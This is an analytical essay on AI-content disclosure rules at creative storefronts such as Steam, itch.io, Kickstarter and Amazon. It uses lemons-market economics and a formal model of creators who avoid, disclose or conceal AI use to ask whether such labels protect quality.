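# Does mandatory disclosure of AI-generated content protect quality in creative marketplaces?

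## What storefronts ask creators to disclose about AI

Since 2023, online storefronts for games, books and crowdfunded projects have begun to require creators to declare their use of generative AI, meaning models that learn from large datasets and produce new text, images, sound or code. Some storefronts show the declaration to buyers as an AI label, while others keep it private. These disclosure rules fall between banning AI-generated work and ignoring how a work was made, and people disagree about how they affect quality. They might stop careless work from crowding out good work, but they might also push creators to hide their AI use or discourage buyers from choosing good work that involves AI.

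Suppose a buyer is choosing between two role-playing games at the same price on Steam, Valve's PC games store. On one store page, under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure", the developer explains that a model produced the portraits of minor characters. The other page has no such section. The buyer now knows how the first game's portraits were made, but not whether they are any good. The buyer can't conclude that the second game was made without AI. Its developer may have used none, used it only for purposes that Valve exempts, or used it for the artwork and concealed this.

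According to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026), developers of about half the games released on Steam in October 2026 disclosed AI-generated content, up from 1.7% in January 2024, when Valve introduced its disclosure rule. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the rival company Epic Games, opposes the labels and likened them to a scarlet letter, as Koselke (2026) reported in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*.

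### What "protecting quality" could mean

In the plainest sense, a rule protects quality if the works on sale are better than they would be without it. Girdwood (2026) reported in *Itch.io deletes terabytes of AI spam and enforces TTRPG disclosures* that uploads to the indie games storefront itch.io doubled from 3,000 to 6,000 a day within two months in the autumn of 2026, largely because some users were posting dozens of AI-made projects each. Buyers browsing such a store have to search longer for a good game, even if all the good ones are still there.

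A rule could also protect quality by keeping skilled creators at work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) describes how they might leave: if telling practised work from cheap imitation is more trouble than it is worth, buyers pay the same for both, and people who spent years learning a craft must compete on price with output that costs almost nothing. Replies to *Generative AI Disclosure tagging* (leafo, 2024), an administrator's announcement of itch.io's AI tags, offer some anecdotal support. One user said the flood of AI material in the assets section had led them to stop publishing there, and that they would return if the filters worked. But another user was making a role-playing game and could not have done so without AI-generated art. A rule that brings back the first creator may discourage the second, and both put effort into their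 work.

Some buyers want a person to have made the work. This provenance preference can be separate from their judgement of its quality. PCGamesN points to *Arc Raiders*, a very successful game whose developers used text-to-speech tools to generate character voice lines. A player might enjoy the game a great deal and still wish that actors had recorded every line. An accurate label would help that player avoid it, but would not change the quality of the games on sale.

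From here on, quality means how good a work seems to buyers who do not know how it was made. A disclosure rule protects quality in this sense if it improves the works on sale or keeps skilled creators working. Helping buyers find the kind of authorship they want is a separate benefit that may justify a label on its own, but evidence that labels provide it does not show that the works have improved.

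### The choices behind a disclosure rule

Storefronts that require disclosure have to decide which uses of AI count, and Valve has changed its answer. In 2024, its *Content Survey*, the questionnaire that developers complete before Valve reviews a game, required them to describe any content "created with the help of AI tools during development", such as art, code and sound. Read literally, this covered much work that players would never notice. In January 2026, Valve rewrote the form to acknowledge that many development environments have AI tools built in and to exempt the efficiency gains from using them. The form now covers content that ships with the game and that players consume. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI* lists the scope as artwork, audio, localisation, narrative, marketing materials, the game's Steam page and assets for Steam's community features. A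 developer who draws every image in the game by hand must therefore still disclose an AI-generated picture at the top of its store page.

Valve treats live-generated content separately from other AI content. A model produces this material while the game is running, such as the replies of a character the player can talk to freely. Reviewers cannot inspect it all in advance, so Valve also asks developers what guardrails keep the model from producing illegal content. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* notes that players can report such content through a button in the Steam overlay. In the *Content Survey*, Valve declined to sell games that generate adult sexual content live.

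Backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter pay before the product exists, so the company asks creators two separate yes/no questions, whether the campaign page contains any generative AI and whether the final project will (*Can I use AI-generated content in my project?*). Anyone who answers yes must explain which parts use it and how. Kickstarter also requires design and technology projects to include a video of a real prototype, not AI-generated footage, mainly to show that the product works rather than to establish who made the video.

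Storefronts also differ in who sees the disclosure. When Valve announced its rule, it promised to put much of each disclosure on the game's store page, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024). Kickstarter prints a standard sentence on the project page along with the creator's explanation. Amazon added a rule for its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, as Cader (2023) reported in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require authors to inform Amazon but do not mention informing readers. Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026* says the declaration does not appear on a book's product page, though this guide is a weak source because it comes from a software vendor's blog. If that is right, the declaration might help Amazon screen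 books, but it cannot help readers choose between them.

On itch.io, the creator's answer about AI use becomes a searchable tag. A "yes" adds the tag "AI Generated", with further tags for graphics, sound, text and dialogue, or code. A "no" adds the tag "No AI", and a page with no answer gets neither. This is more informative than Steam's system, where a missing notice can mean several different things. It also means that a creator who used AI has to make a false public statement to get the "No AI" tag.

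It is less clear whether storefronts check these disclosures. Valve's staff compare the survey answers with the game and its store page, and in November 2026 Valve said that its reviewers look at whether developers have properly disclosed AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). They check mature content in the same review, which is easier because a reviewer who plays through a game will see a sex scene but often can't tell whether a person or a model made the background art. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* calls the disclosures voluntary, although Valve requires them, and says the true number of games with AI content is probably higher than the declared number. On itch.io, the administrator expected to rely on reports from users. A storefront can also test the files, as the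 music service Deezer does with its own detector.

Penalties for a missing or false declaration vary widely. Developers who break Steam's rule risk having their game removed, according to a 2024 interview in *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, from PRV, Sweden's intellectual property office. In *Introducing Our AI Policy*, which took effect on 29 August 2023, Kickstarter warned that it might suspend projects with undisclosed AI and would limit new submissions from people who misrepresent a project. Amazon rejects or removes books that break its guidelines, and authors can appeal. Itch.io has a milder penalty in its *Content creator quality guidelines*, under which it can drop a page from its browse and search listings but leaves it available to anyone with the link.

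The last choice is whether disclosure affects how easily buyers find the work or how much its creator earns. Cao cites Spotify's statement that it does not lower a track's ranking because of responsible AI disclosure, and a similar statement from YouTube about audience reach and payment, and concludes that such labels leave the rewards for AI content largely intact. This is a fair description of what the platforms do, but it leaves out audiences, who can respond to a label by listening to something else or not buying. Disclosure directly affects visibility on itch.io, where users have been able to filter search results by AI disclosure since November 2026. They can also filter by what the AI was used for, such as graphics or code, as Takenaka (2026) reported in *AI製ゲーム激増のPCゲーム公開サイトitch.ioにて「AIフィルター」実装*. Creators who disclose AI use therefore disappear from some users' searches, which they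 could have avoided by lying, at least until someone reported the page.

### How the rules compare

The table lists the approaches of six storefronts. BackerKit, a crowdfunding site, is near the strict end because it announced restrictions on AI-generated content (BackerKit, 2023). The Epic Games Store is at the other end because it showed no disclosure comparable to Steam's in November 2025.

| Storefront | Approach | What the rule covers | Who sees the declaration |
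|---|---|---|---|
| BackerKit | Restricts AI-generated content | Projects on the site | Not a labelling rule |
| Kickstarter | Labels, and bans projects that AI output dominates | Any generative AI on the campaign page or in the final project | Backers, with the creator's explanation |
| itch.io | Labels, and delists mass-produced pages as spam | Graphics, sound, text and code from generative AI | Buyers, through tags and search filters |
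| Steam | Labels | AI content that players consume, including marketing; live-generated content, with its guardrails | Buyers, on the store page |
| Amazon (self-publishing) | Asks privately | AI-generated text, images and translations | Amazon |
| Epic Games Store | No comparable label (November 2025) | Nothing comparable to Steam's rule | Nobody |

Some storefronts mix these approaches within a single policy. According to Girdwood, DriveThruRPG and Roll20, two marketplaces for tabletop games, ban the resale of standalone AI art but allow some AI-made assets inside larger products if the publisher discloses them. Kickstarter warns creators that disclosure does not make a project acceptable, and its staff can reject one that relies too heavily on AI even if the creator fully discloses its use.

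The effect of labels is hard to isolate when a storefront introduces them alongside other measures. In November 2026, itch.io deleted terabytes of bulk AI uploads, added its search filter, and extended compulsory disclosure from game assets to tabletop games, books, comics and soundtracks. If its listings are better a year from now, the deletions may be the main reason. Itch.io also asks video game developers to tag AI material but doesn't require it, so a missing tag on a video game may only mean that the developer never filled in the form.

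### Where assistance ends and generation begins

Most of these rules distinguish work that a model produced from work that a person produced with a model's help. Amazon draws this line most explicitly. It counts text, images and translations created by an AI tool as AI-generated, even if the author edits them substantially. If the author created the content and used AI to brainstorm, refine it or check it for errors, the work is AI-assisted and the author doesn't have to disclose the AI use. The line is less clear when applied to particular jobs.

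The storefronts more or less agree that a developer who writes a game's menus in English and has a model translate them into Japanese should disclose it. Valve includes localisation in its 2026 scope. Amazon would treat the same translation in a book as AI-generated, however carefully a Japanese speaker revised it. On itch.io the translation needs a tag because the text comes from a language model. One user in the 2024 thread wondered whether an ordinary online translation service would count too, a reasonable question now that such services may run on similar models. The problem is that the developer's store page carries the same heading as that of a game with generated art, music and plot. Buyers will see the difference if they read the explanation underneath or filter on itch.io for graphics only, but not if they read only the heading.

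An AI sketch that an artist paints over is harder to classify. Suppose a model produces a rough picture of a castle, and the artist keeps the composition but repaints every part of it. The artist could honestly describe the result as an AI image with heavy edits, which Amazon asks creators to declare, or as a new painting from an AI idea, which it does not. On itch.io, an asset that consists of AI output needs the tag even if its creator modified it afterwards, but it is unclear whether a fully repainted picture still consists of AI output. On Steam, the answer seems to depend on the year. The 2024 wording applied because the artist had the help of AI tools during development. Under the 2026 wording, the developer could argue that the sketch never shipped and that players see only the painting.

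Some developers read the disclosure rule more broadly. The remake of *Tomb Raider* carries Steam's AI disclosure, although its studio, Crystal Dynamics, describes the content of the finished game as human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* pointed out that, on this account, Valve's current rule did not require a notice. If some studios disclose more than they must out of caution and others disclose as little as they can, a label will partly reflect how a developer interprets the form. When an artist has repainted an AI-generated sketch, the final file may not show whether disclosure was required.

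Steam and itch.io differ on whether developers must disclose AI-generated code. Valve's 2024 *Content Survey* for Steam listed code among the content to declare. Since January 2026, Valve has treated coding assistants as efficiency tools that need no disclosure. Code does ship with a game, but players do not consume it as they do art or music. On itch.io, code still has its own tag. The site's administrator said that developers must declare chatbot code they paste into a project, but not questions they ask a chatbot in order to learn. The same game can therefore honestly carry an "AI Generated" tag on itch.io and no notice on Steam.

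Valve's exemption makes sense if the label is meant to identify careless work. One itch.io user predicted that most games would carry the tag if developers were honest about code, and a tag on most games would not help anyone choose between them. But Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games* found that 56% of about 3,000 Steam users surveyed wanted developers to disclose AI coding helpers. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that surprise surprise* reported that 88.4% of industry workers surveyed thought Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI, and almost half disagreed with the narrower scope. Some respondents may care how a game was made, and some may distrust a rule that leaves developers to judge what counts.

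Valve narrowed what developers need to declare, so counts of labelled Steam games from before and after January 2026 use different definitions. A game with AI-written code and hand-drawn art needed a declaration in 2025 but no longer does. The share of new releases with a disclosure still rose to about half by October 2026.

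## Why hidden AI use could lower quality, and when a label helps

Cao's account of skilled creators losing out to cheap imitation is an example of adverse selection, in which good products leave a market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Akerlof (1970) explained this in *The Market for "Lemons"* using second-hand cars. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Owners learn over time whether their car is a lemon, but buyers can't tell by looking it over. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

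In Akerlof's numerical version, the market collapses. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average quality of those cars is p/2, which buyers value at 1.5 × p/2, or three-quarters of the price. This is true at every price, so buyers never buy.

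A market can also seem stable and then lose its good products suddenly. In an example from *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), buyers value good cars at $2,000 and lemons at $1,000, and owners of good cars want at least $1,600. Good cars stay on sale as long as lemons make up no more than 40% of the cars. Above that share, buyers will pay less than $1,600 for an average car, so owners withdraw all the good cars at once. A storefront could cross such a threshold quickly, because generative AI makes careless work very cheap to produce in bulk.

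Individual makers have little reason to keep average quality up. A developer who spends another year on a game raises the average slightly and shares the reward with every careless competitor. Akerlof also pointed out that dishonest sellers cause more harm than their customers' losses, because they also drive honest sellers out of business.

### What buyers can find out, and when

How closely a storefront resembles the used-car market depends on what its buyers can learn about a work. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* separated search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay, from experience qualities, which they discover only afterwards. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which buyers struggle to judge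 even after the purchase, such as whether a car needed the repair a mechanic made.

*The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommended applying the terms "search", "experience" and "credence" to single attributes rather than whole goods. This suits creative work because one game can have all three kinds of attribute. Buyers can see its art style in screenshots and can tell whether the story holds up after some hours of play. They may never learn whether a person or a model painted the portraits, unless the pictures contain an obvious slip or somebody at the studio talks.

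Buyers can mostly judge quality once they have used a product, which makes it an experience quality, but AI origin is mostly a credence quality, which they may be unable to check even then. A player who finds the game dull can say so in a review and avoid the developer next time, while one who wrongly believes that an artist painted the portraits has no reason to complain and may never learn the truth. An AI label tells buyers something they could not discover for themselves, and is meant to help them predict quality before they pay. It can do so only if AI use and carelessness go together.

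### A market of careful and careless makers

Suppose buyers value careful work at 10 and careless work at 2. A careful maker needs 6 per sale to stay in business, and a careless one needs 1. Buyers can't tell the works apart, so they pay the average value. If half the works are careful, the average is 6 and careful makers just cover their costs. If careless work multiplies until only a quarter of works are careful, the average falls to 4, careful makers leave, and buyers pay 2 for what remains. Each careful work that disappears is a loss, because buyers valued it at 10 and it cost only 6 to supply.

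Now suppose the storefront introduces an AI label and every maker applies it honestly. AI is used by 80% of careless makers (60 of the 75) and 40% of careful makers (10 of the 25). The unlabelled works then come from 15 careful and 15 careless makers, so buyers pay 6 for them. The labelled works come from 10 careful and 60 careless makers and are worth about 3.1 on average. The label keeps the 15 careful makers who avoid AI but drives out the 10 who use it, although buyers would value their work just as highly if they could tell it was made with care.

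Without the label, all 25 careful makers would have left, so the storefront has gained. But suppose it introduces the same label earlier, while half the works are still carefully made and all makers earn enough to stay. With the same rates of AI use, the price of unlabelled works rises to 8 and that of labelled works falls to about 4.7. Twenty careful makers then leave who would have stayed without the label, so even an honest and informative label can damage a working market.

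If careful makers use AI as often as careless ones, buyers learn nothing about quality from the label. When the rate of AI use is 80% in both groups, labelled and unlabelled works are each worth 4, and every careful maker leaves. Labels may become less informative in real markets as skilled people also start to use AI tools routinely.

Concealing AI use has a similar effect. In the case where the label saved 15 careful makers, if half of the 60 careless AI users don't disclose, the unlabelled works come from 15 careful and 45 careless makers. The average value of those works falls to 4, and the label no longer protects the careful makers. The table shows what buyers would pay in each case before any makers leave.

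| Case | Unlabelled: careful / careless | Price | Labelled: careful / careless | Price | Careful makers who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label, half the works careful | 50 / 50 | 6 | None | None | 50 of 50 |
| No label, a quarter careful | 25 / 75 | 4 | None | None | 0 of 25 |
| Honest label, a quarter careful, careless makers use AI more | 15 / 15 | 6 | 10 / 60 | 3.1 | 15 of 25 |
| Honest label, half careful, careless makers use AI more | 30 / 10 | 8 | 20 / 40 | 4.7 | 30 of 50 |
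| Honest label, a quarter careful, equal AI use | 5 / 15 | 4 | 20 / 60 | 4 | 0 of 25 |
| A quarter careful, half of careless AI users conceal | 15 / 45 | 4 | 10 / 30 | 4 | 0 of 25 |

The round numbers in this example make the label look more fragile than it need be. Careful makers have no margin at a price of 6, so a single concealer would push them out. If they needed only 5 per sale, ten of the 60 careless AI users could conceal before the careful makers left. But careless AI users still have a strong incentive to conceal, because they get about 3.1 if they disclose and nearly 6 if they don't, unless the storefront can detect and punish concealment. Having some honest sellers may not be enough either. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, found in a formal model that the presence of honest sellers does not by itself make trade more likely.

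The example also assumes that buyers know how many careful and careless makers use AI. If buyers overestimate the share of AI users who are careless, labelled work will sell for less than its average value.

Some experimental evidence suggests that buyers can make good use of an incomplete signal. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants delegate decisions, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, to an AI system they chose from a pool of ten, some of which were poor. Each system's quality combined its accuracy with a score for the data behind it, and some participants saw only the accuracy. They avoided poor systems at high rates, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the pool. A storefront's label is a weaker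 signal, because the accuracy scores were true and measured part of the quality directly.

### Why honest creators can't simply say "no AI"

If buyers pay more for work made without AI, its makers have good reason to say so, and a storefront might not need a disclosure rule. Economists call the general argument for this unravelling. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can be vague about the number, but can't lie. If a box is labelled "at least six", buyers can conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore reveals the number.

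Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything. Autor described unravelling as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, with good products pulling down the price of bad ones rather than the reverse. Whether a market unravels or has a lemons problem depends on whether sellers have a believable and affordable way to disclose.

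If the argument held for AI, everyone who avoided AI would say so, buyers would assume that anyone who stayed silent had used it, and a compulsory label would add nothing. Grossman distinguished laws that force sellers to disclose from laws against lying, and assumed that sellers do not lie so that he could isolate the effect of forced disclosure. But sellers in many markets stay silent, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review, treats the reasons as one of its three main theoretical questions. Several of the argument's premises fail for AI use.

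Buyers must be able to verify the claim. Anyone can count apples or weigh a diamond, but people can't check the claim of the doctor in Grossman's example to be the best in the world. "No AI" has a clearer meaning, but buyers would have to verify that the creator never used AI during months of private work, and the finished file may contain no evidence either way.

Disclosure must also cost almost nothing. Typing "no AI" is free, but proving it could mean keeping every draft, recording work sessions or paying an auditor. In an example from Autor, buyers value paintings at one and a half times what they are worth to their owners. If an appraisal costs $5,000, owners get one only for paintings worth at least $10,000 to them, and the rest go unsold. Similarly, a large studio could afford to prove that it used no AI, but a student selling a $3 game could not.

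Buyers have to know that the seller is informed, as the apple seller is. A developer who bought textures from an asset shop, or hired a freelancer, may not know whether AI made the work. Buyers may then be unable to tell that developer from a dishonest one who does know.

Finally, buyers must distrust silence and notice when a seller is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A Steam customer can't tell whether a developer who admits to using AI for a game's portraits also used it for the dialogue. Silence also means something different under a compulsory rule, because honest developers who used no AI leave out Steam's disclosure section. A customer who took its absence as a bad sign would be punishing them for following the rule.

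Buyers also differ in taste. Some players refuse to buy games with AI voices, for example, while others don't care. Grossman assumed that all buyers were alike, so they agreed on which news was good. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, a firm may prefer to hide its quality even if disclosure is free.

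Buyers can easily believe a seller who says "we used AI", because few sellers gain by saying it falsely. They have little reason to believe "no AI", which is the claim sellers want to make. Nelson explained the difference with Pepto-Bismol, a stomach medicine. Its makers would call it the most soothing remedy even if it were the least soothing, so customers learn nothing from the boast. Customers can believe that it treats upset stomachs, because that description turns away people looking for a cure for athlete's foot. Saying "no AI" turns away almost nobody, so a careless AI user can easily make the same claim. A compulsory disclosure rule helps mainly by putting every creator on record, so that the storefront can punish false answers, but it doesn't make "no AI" any easier to verify.

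### Reviews, refunds, demos and reputation

Storefronts already have other defences against careless work. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, and online sellers have their own versions. These address quality directly, whereas AI use is only an indirect clue to it. Where they work well, an AI label can add little for a buyer who cares only about quality.

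A demo or sample chapter lets buyers judge part of the work before paying, but a careless maker can polish the opening and neglect the rest.

Refunds resemble the warranties in Grossman's paper. A seller who can't prove quality can promise to pay if something goes wrong, and the promise costs a good seller less because things go wrong less often. Grossman's basic model assumes that customers can't influence the outcome, but buyers of creative work can, by finishing a short game and then asking for a refund. If a storefront limits refunds to prevent this, buyers aren't protected against a game that gets much worse twenty hours in.

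Reviews and reputation protect buyers for longer. In Nelson's account, customers influence experience qualities mainly by choosing whether to buy again. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) built on an earlier model in which sellers maintain quality because they expect profitable sales in future. In the worked example, a careful newcomer sells at 4, losing 2 per sale, until buyers learn the quality of the work from reviews and the price rises to 10. Each sale then earns 4 more than the maker needs, which makes up for the loss on two early sales. A careful maker who expects enough later sales can therefore afford the early losses.

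Reviews need a first group of customers willing to take a chance, and a newcomer on a crowded storefront may not find any. Akerlof observed that chain restaurants in the United States mostly stand beside highways between cities, where travellers don't know the local places. Buyers facing thousands of unfamiliar games may similarly stick to studios they know. Careless makers also have less to fear from bad reviews than the theory suggests, because in the example they earn 3 per sale before the reviews arrive and can then start again under a new name. Erlei and colleagues, summarising earlier research, likewise warned that reputation alone may be too noisy or too easy to manipulate in large, anonymous markets.

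So buyers can learn the most from an AI label when a creator has no track record. These creators may also be hurt most by the label. A newcomer who can't pay an illustrator is more likely than an established studio to need AI-generated art, and has no earlier games to reassure buyers who see the label.

### The case for a label when quality is equal

Another argument for disclosure doesn't depend on quality. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Noti-Victor (2025) argued that people have an interest in knowing whether a human made a work, even when they couldn't tell from the work itself. The article opens with Marvel's 2023 series *Secret Invasion*. Most viewers saw nothing unusual in its opening credits until the director said that AI had generated the images. Many then objected, although the images hadn't changed.

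Noti-Victor, a law professor, gave three reasons why audiences might care whether a work was made with AI. They may worry about AI replacing human workers, value the authenticity of human work, or feel attached to a particular artist whose voice or style a model imitates. He accepted that the law need not respect every such preference, so he also argued that people read books and listen to songs partly to encounter another person, and through this develop their own identity, ethics and politics. In his view, hidden AI authorship interferes with that exchange and reduces art to entertainment. He did not object to AI authorship itself, but considered hiding it "a kind of deception", according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*.

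One objection is that a person who enjoys a work has received what they paid for. This is persuasive for buyers who care only about enjoyment, and they can ignore a label, but it is less so for buyers who paid partly to support an artist. A literary critic might object that readers create a text's meaning and the author's intentions don't matter. Noti-Victor traces this view to Roland Barthes and replies that even if intentions don't matter, it can still matter that author and reader are both human.

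Ghostwriting is a harder case. The law does not require publishers to name a ghostwriter, and Literary Hub's *Ghost Writing* observes that readers of celebrity memoirs rarely look for one. Noti-Victor held that ghostwriting does not pose the same problem as hidden AI use. His argument partly supports this, since a ghostwritten book still comes from a human. But someone who buys a singer's memoir usually wants to hear from that singer. If audiences accept a ghostwriter instead, their interest in authorship may be weaker than he suggests, or it may depend on what they have come to expect from a genre.

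*The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work*, a 2026 forum essay, bases its approach on the idea that only a human can be held accountable for the work. On that view, a real name on the cover might matter more than a list of the tools used. But a name doesn't help a buyer who wants to avoid AI-generated voices.

Even if Noti-Victor is right, his argument supports a narrower label than most storefronts use. He distinguished AI that generates the creative heart of a work from AI that only assists. Steam's rule covers machine-translated menus, which would rarely count as the creative heart of a game.

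Buyers' preference for human-made work can also affect quality indirectly, by keeping some skilled creators at work. Suppose careful and careless makers use AI equally often, so that labelled and unlabelled works are each worth 4. If buyers will pay 2 extra for human-made work, the price of unlabelled works rises to 6, and the five careful makers who avoid AI can stay in the market. The 15 careless makers who avoid AI receive the same premium, as does anyone who conceals their AI use. Bad reviews are unlikely to correct this, because a buyer can finish and enjoy a work without learning that AI was used.

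## A model of creators who can disclose, conceal or avoid AI

The example of careful and careless makers assumed a given amount of concealment. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) instead works out how many creators would choose to conceal. In its model, each creator can avoid AI, use it openly, or use it and hide it, and picks whichever pays best. The platform decides whether to require disclosure and how heavily to punish creators who break the rule.

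The model is meant for platforms like YouTube and Facebook, which keep a share of what each work earns from its audience. It also fits a storefront fairly well if sales take the place of views, although it has no prices.

### How the model works

Every creator makes one work. A human-made work has quality 1 and costs c to make. An AI work has quality v, which can be above or below 1, and costs δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. Each work earns revenue equal to the quality the audience perceives, and the platform keeps a share r of that revenue.

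Audiences value a work less once they know that AI made it. They see a work of quality v as having quality fv, where f is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well a creator's audience accepts AI. A portrait painter's followers might have an f of 0.2, and people shopping for wallpaper patterns an f of 0.9. Creators are spread evenly across the range, so half have an f below 0.5.

If a creator conceals AI use, the platform's detector catches the work with probability β. The audience then marks the work down further, from fv to fkv, because the creator hid the AI use, and the platform imposes a penalty p. If the detector misses the work, the audience takes it for human-made and values it at the full v.

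| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Quality of AI work (human work is 1) | 1 |
| c | Cost of making a work by hand | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost of AI work as a fraction of c | 0.5 |
| r | Platform's commission | 0.3 |
| β | Chance that the detector is right | 0.6 |
| f | Audience's acceptance of AI | Varies from 0 to 1 |
| k | Extra discount after a creator is caught | 0.8 |
| p | Penalty after a creator is caught | 0 at first |

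The values of c, r, β and k are the ones Wu and colleagues used in their figures. Setting v to 1 makes AI work exactly as good as human work. Under a disclosure rule, a creator's profit from each choice is:

- Avoid AI: (1 − r) − c
- Use AI and conceal it: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc
- Use AI and disclose it: (1 − r)fv − δc

A creator is indifferent between concealing and disclosing when the last two are equal. Both include the same production cost and the same commission, which cancel out and leave:

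fv = β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v

Collecting the terms in f on one side gives fv(1 − βk) = (1 − β)v − βp, so the point of indifference is:

f = [(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)]

With no penalty, v also cancels out, and the boundary is (1 − β)/(1 − βk), or 0.4/0.52, which is about 0.77. Creators whose audiences' acceptance of AI is above that boundary disclose their AI use, however good or bad AI work is, because they lose little by disclosing.

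Avoiding AI earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Concealing it earns 0.7(0.48f + 0.4) − 0.25, so the two are equally profitable when f is about 0.51. As a result, 51% of creators avoid AI, 26% conceal it and 23% disclose it. For a creator in the middle group with an f of 0.6, concealing AI earns about 0.23, compared with 0.20 for avoiding it and 0.17 for disclosing it.

### What penalties and better detection do

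A penalty shrinks the middle group, the concealers, from both ends, and the group disappears when the penalty reaches about 0.11, or 11% of what a human-made work earns before commission. Creators with an f below about 0.64 then avoid AI, and the rest disclose it. Roughly half of the former concealers now avoid AI and the other half disclose it.

This penalty is mild compared with removal, which Steam threatens. If a detected work lost all its revenue, a detection chance of 36% or more would deter everyone in the example from concealing AI use. A game that a storefront removes after months of sales loses much less than all its revenue, so deterring concealment would require a higher chance of detection.

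Better detection can replace the penalty. With β at 0.7 and no penalty, the share of creators who conceal falls from 26% to 7%, and these creators have an f between about 0.61 and 0.68. Nobody conceals once β exceeds about 0.74. At a β of 0.9, concealing beats disclosing only for creators with an f below about 0.36, and they do better by avoiding AI. The boundary between avoiding and disclosing is again 0.64, because neither choice depends on the detector.

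### Who gains from the rule

Wu and colleagues compared the disclosure rule with a platform that has no such rule but still runs the detector and labels whatever it catches. The platform doesn't punish creators whose AI work is caught, and audiences don't feel deceived by them. In the example, everyone with an f above about 0.40 then uses AI, and undetected AI work makes up 24% of all works.

A disclosure rule raises the platform's income per work from 0.268 to 0.281 if the penalty is large enough to end concealment, but only to 0.269 if the platform doesn't penalize concealment.

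The rule affects the platform's revenue in two opposite ways. Some creators return to making work by hand, which audiences value in full, and this adds about 0.068 to average revenue before the split. But audiences now discount the work of all creators who keep using AI, whereas the detector used to miss 40% of them, and this lowers average revenue by about 0.026.

The table below applies the same formulas to worse and better AI. Each cell compares no rule with a rule that ends concealment. Average quality is measured before any discount for AI use.

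| AI quality | Creators who avoid AI | Average quality | Platform's income | Creators' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67% → 80% | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.273 → 0.284 | 0.218 → 0.211 |
| 1.0 | 40% → 64% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.268 → 0.281 | 0.274 → 0.245 |
| 1.2 | 23% → 54% | 1.15 → 1.09 | 0.282 → 0.289 | 0.351 → 0.291 |

The rule moves creators from AI to handwork, so it raises average quality only if AI work is worse than human work. In the bottom row, where AI work is 20% better, the platform still profits from a rule that lowers the average quality of what it offers. A platform's decision to adopt a disclosure rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule protects quality.

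Wu and colleagues concluded that disclosure suits the platform only when AI's quality and its cost saving are both intermediate. In the example, the rule benefits the platform when quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Above that range, the discount applies to too much good AI work. Below it, nobody uses AI at all in their own algebra, so the rule makes no difference, although they explained the lower limit by saying that a rule discourages people from adopting AI when it is still poor.

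The claim about cost also needs qualifying. With AI quality at 1.2, the rule is worthwhile only if AI work costs between about 9% and 72% of what human work costs. If AI costs less than that, most creators keep using it and the discount applies to nearly everything on the platform. If AI costs more, the creators who go back to working without it are mostly ones whose audiences didn't much mind AI. But when AI and human work are equally good, the rule is worthwhile in this example whatever the cost saving.

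### Why the best penalty changes as AI improves

Wu and colleagues described the platform's best penalty as high at first, then partial, and finally zero as AI improves. "High" here means enough to stop everyone from concealing, and a small penalty is enough while AI is poor. In the example, no penalty is needed until AI quality reaches about 0.84. The best penalty is 0.11 at a quality of 1 and rises to 0.31 at 1.3.

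The best penalty then stays at 0.31 while AI keeps improving, and some creators start to conceal again. At an AI quality of 1.5, stopping them all would require a penalty of 0.44, and the platform would rather tolerate some concealment than have so much good work carry a label that audiences dislike. At an AI quality of about 1.88, the best penalty drops to zero and nobody makes work by hand any more.

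A platform free to choose would drop the disclosure rule at about 1.36, so it would never reach that last stage or most of the partial stage. These later stages matter mainly where a law requires the platform to keep the rule.

### Why creators lose

Creators' average profit falls by about 11% in the example with equal quality. The platform gains less than half what they lose, largely because more creators now pay the full cost of making work by hand.

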